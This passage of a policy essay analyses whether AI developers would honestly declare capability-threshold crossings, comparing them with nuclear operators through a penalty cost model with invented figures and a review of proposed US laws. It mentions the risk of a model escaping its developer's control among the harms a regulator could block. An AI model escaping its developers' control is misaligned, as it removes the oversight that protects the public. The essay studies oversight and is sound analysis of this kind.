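Suppose the progress index shows a doubling on 1 March. A researcher attributes it to a change in one of the tests, removes that test and gets a factor of 1.8, so the company declares nothing. An auditor who arrives in September can recalculate the index with and without the test, and can rerun the test on the stored model. If the test was sound, the company should have declared a crossing by 15 March. If the company had kept only the corrected figure of 1.8, the auditor would have no reason to question it.

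Record-keeping can also make employees less candid in writing. A researcher who knows that an auditor will read every message may say "I think we've crossed the threshold" in the corridor instead of writing it down. Control-room staff face the same temptation, but instruments automatically record much of their evidence. An AI developer's records should therefore consist mainly of automatic logs, supplemented by employees' opinions. The law would also have to avoid penalizing early suspicions that turn out to be mistaken, or employees would keep their suspicions to themselves.

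### What a declaration would cost a developer

No nuclear plant operator wants an emergency, but AI developers spend billions of dollars trying to make their models more capable, so crossing a capability threshold may be a sign that the company has succeeded. Crossing one isn't an offence, and a law could say so. But declaring it may delay the product that the company has just built.

The earlier formula, in which declaring is cheaper when C < p × F + H, also works for an AI developer. The cost of declaring (C) now includes product delays and new safeguards, and H is the expected harm to the company from adding safeguards late. Suppose declaring would delay a product by 14 days and lose $20 million a day in profit, so C is $280 million. Suppose also that late safeguards have a 1% chance of leading to a theft or accident costing the company $5 billion, so H is $50 million, and that the chance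 of somebody discovering a missed crossing (p) is 25%.

| Full penalty (F) | Expected penalty | Total cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the highest in California's SB 53 | $250,000 | About $50 million | Silence |
| $920 million | $230 million | $280 million | Equal |
| $1.8 billion, or 3% of a turnover of $60 billion | $450 million | $500 million | Declaring |

The profits, risks and turnover in this example are invented. The EU uses the 3% figure, but neither it nor California currently penalises a developer simply for not declaring this kind of crossing. Still, if the penalty were $1 million, staying silent would cost the developer less than declaring, even if it were certain to be found out. Operators' costs in the earlier example were a few hundred thousand dollars, so a penalty that is adequate for a nuclear plant could be trivial for an AI company.

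A share sale could make a company more or less likely to declare. If a company were selling $40 billion of shares and a declaration lowered the price by 2%, it would lose $800 million. But if it hid a crossing from buyers, they could sue, which raises F. This may be one reason Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that a crossing could be imminent.

Investors may not always punish caution, either. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, having fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. This is weak evidence, because many things can move a share price in one morning.

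#### Why companies have declared early

Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as over a threshold before the companies were sure. This is consistent with the formula, because the main result in the 2025 cases was extra safeguards on products that they released anyway. If C in the example were $30 million for safeguards instead of $280 million for a delay, H alone would exceed it, and the company would declare even without a penalty. The early declarations are therefore good evidence that developers will declare when it costs them little, but weaker evidence of what happens when a declaration stops a product.

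Two developers went further and held back their own work. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra after declaring. Anthropic delayed for six weeks without a declaration or a specific security incident, because it wanted time to improve its security and its model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both cases show that a developer will sometimes voluntarily accept a real disadvantage. But companies announce their own restraint, and outsiders don't know about any threshold crossings they kept quiet, so the public cases probably make developers look more forthcoming than they are.

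Light consequences don't guarantee a declaration either. Under Anthropic's current policy, declaring that it had crossed the AI-research threshold would usually lead to little more than outside review of a heavily redacted report, and Anthropic has not declared. It may believe that it hasn't crossed the threshold. It may also expect political consequences that don't appear in its policy.

#### Keeping the cost away from the declaration

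A law could avoid part of this problem by tying burdensome requirements to something other than the declaration. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model, so the company can't avoid the wait by denying that a particular model has crossed a threshold. The same would be true of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

Some proposals would do the opposite. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed. If the government relied mainly on the company to report reaching that level, and the report halted research, the company would have a strong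 reason to report late. Strict limits may be justified, but they need measurements that don't depend on the company's declaration.

### Facing the same regulator again

A nuclear operator that misleads the NRC must keep dealing with a regulator that distrusts it, because it can't move its plant and may run it for decades. Suppose losing the regulator's trust costs a company $10 million a year in extra inspections. Over a plant's remaining 20 years, that would come to $200 million. An AI developer that expects the race for the most capable models to end in three years would count only $30 million, and might think that winning would make even that irrelevant.

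It is also less clear who the regulator would be. The White House accord depends on an administration's interest in it, and the three bills would set up a new body with no record of fairness or persistence. If developers could choose among private verifiers, a company that disliked one verifier's conclusions could hire another. Freedman of Fathom wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition might produce better tests, but it would also weaken the long relationship that gives an operator a reason to be candid. A central body could get some of the benefits of both competition and a long relationship by licensing several verifiers and assigning them to developers.

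Developers do have reasons to protect their future dealings with governments. Google and OpenAI sell many products to many governments, and all the leading companies will want permission to release their next models. The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a company that misled the federal government could still have to deal with California. If it sold models in Europe, it could also have to deal with the European Commission. These dealings matter most to a company that expects to need permission again soon, which is an argument for frequent, modest approvals over a single large one.

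### Should the company decide at all?

Shift Managers can declare an emergency mainly because people downwind can't wait for a federal decision. A doubling in the speed of research would be serious, but a regulator would have time to consider it for a week. The nuclear comparison could therefore mislead Congress into letting AI companies declare their own emergencies, even though the main reason for giving plant operators that power doesn't apply to AI companies. The MONITOR Act instead requires AI companies to get approval before a release.

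The arguments about information are still good. The company sees the evidence first and understands it best, and approval before release would come too late for a model that had been speeding up research inside the company for months. A regulator that made the decision alone would need the staff to do it and would still depend on the developer for most of its data. A company that wanted to avoid a finding that its model had crossed a threshold would then withhold test results instead of a declaration.

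A law could let either the developer or the regulator declare that a threshold has been crossed. The developer would have to do so by its deadline, and the regulator could do so itself if it disagreed with the developer, much as the European Commission can already classify a model. The NRC may seldom need such a power, because a disagreement about a meter reading is usually easy to settle. Disagreements about AI research are likely to be common and harder to settle, but the regulator would have time to hear the developer's case.

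The regulator would also need the power to act when a developer crosses a threshold. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Faster research wouldn't meet that test by itself, because the harm would come from later models. Under this rule, the regulator could overrule a developer about whether it had crossed the threshold but couldn't block the model until the danger was imminent.
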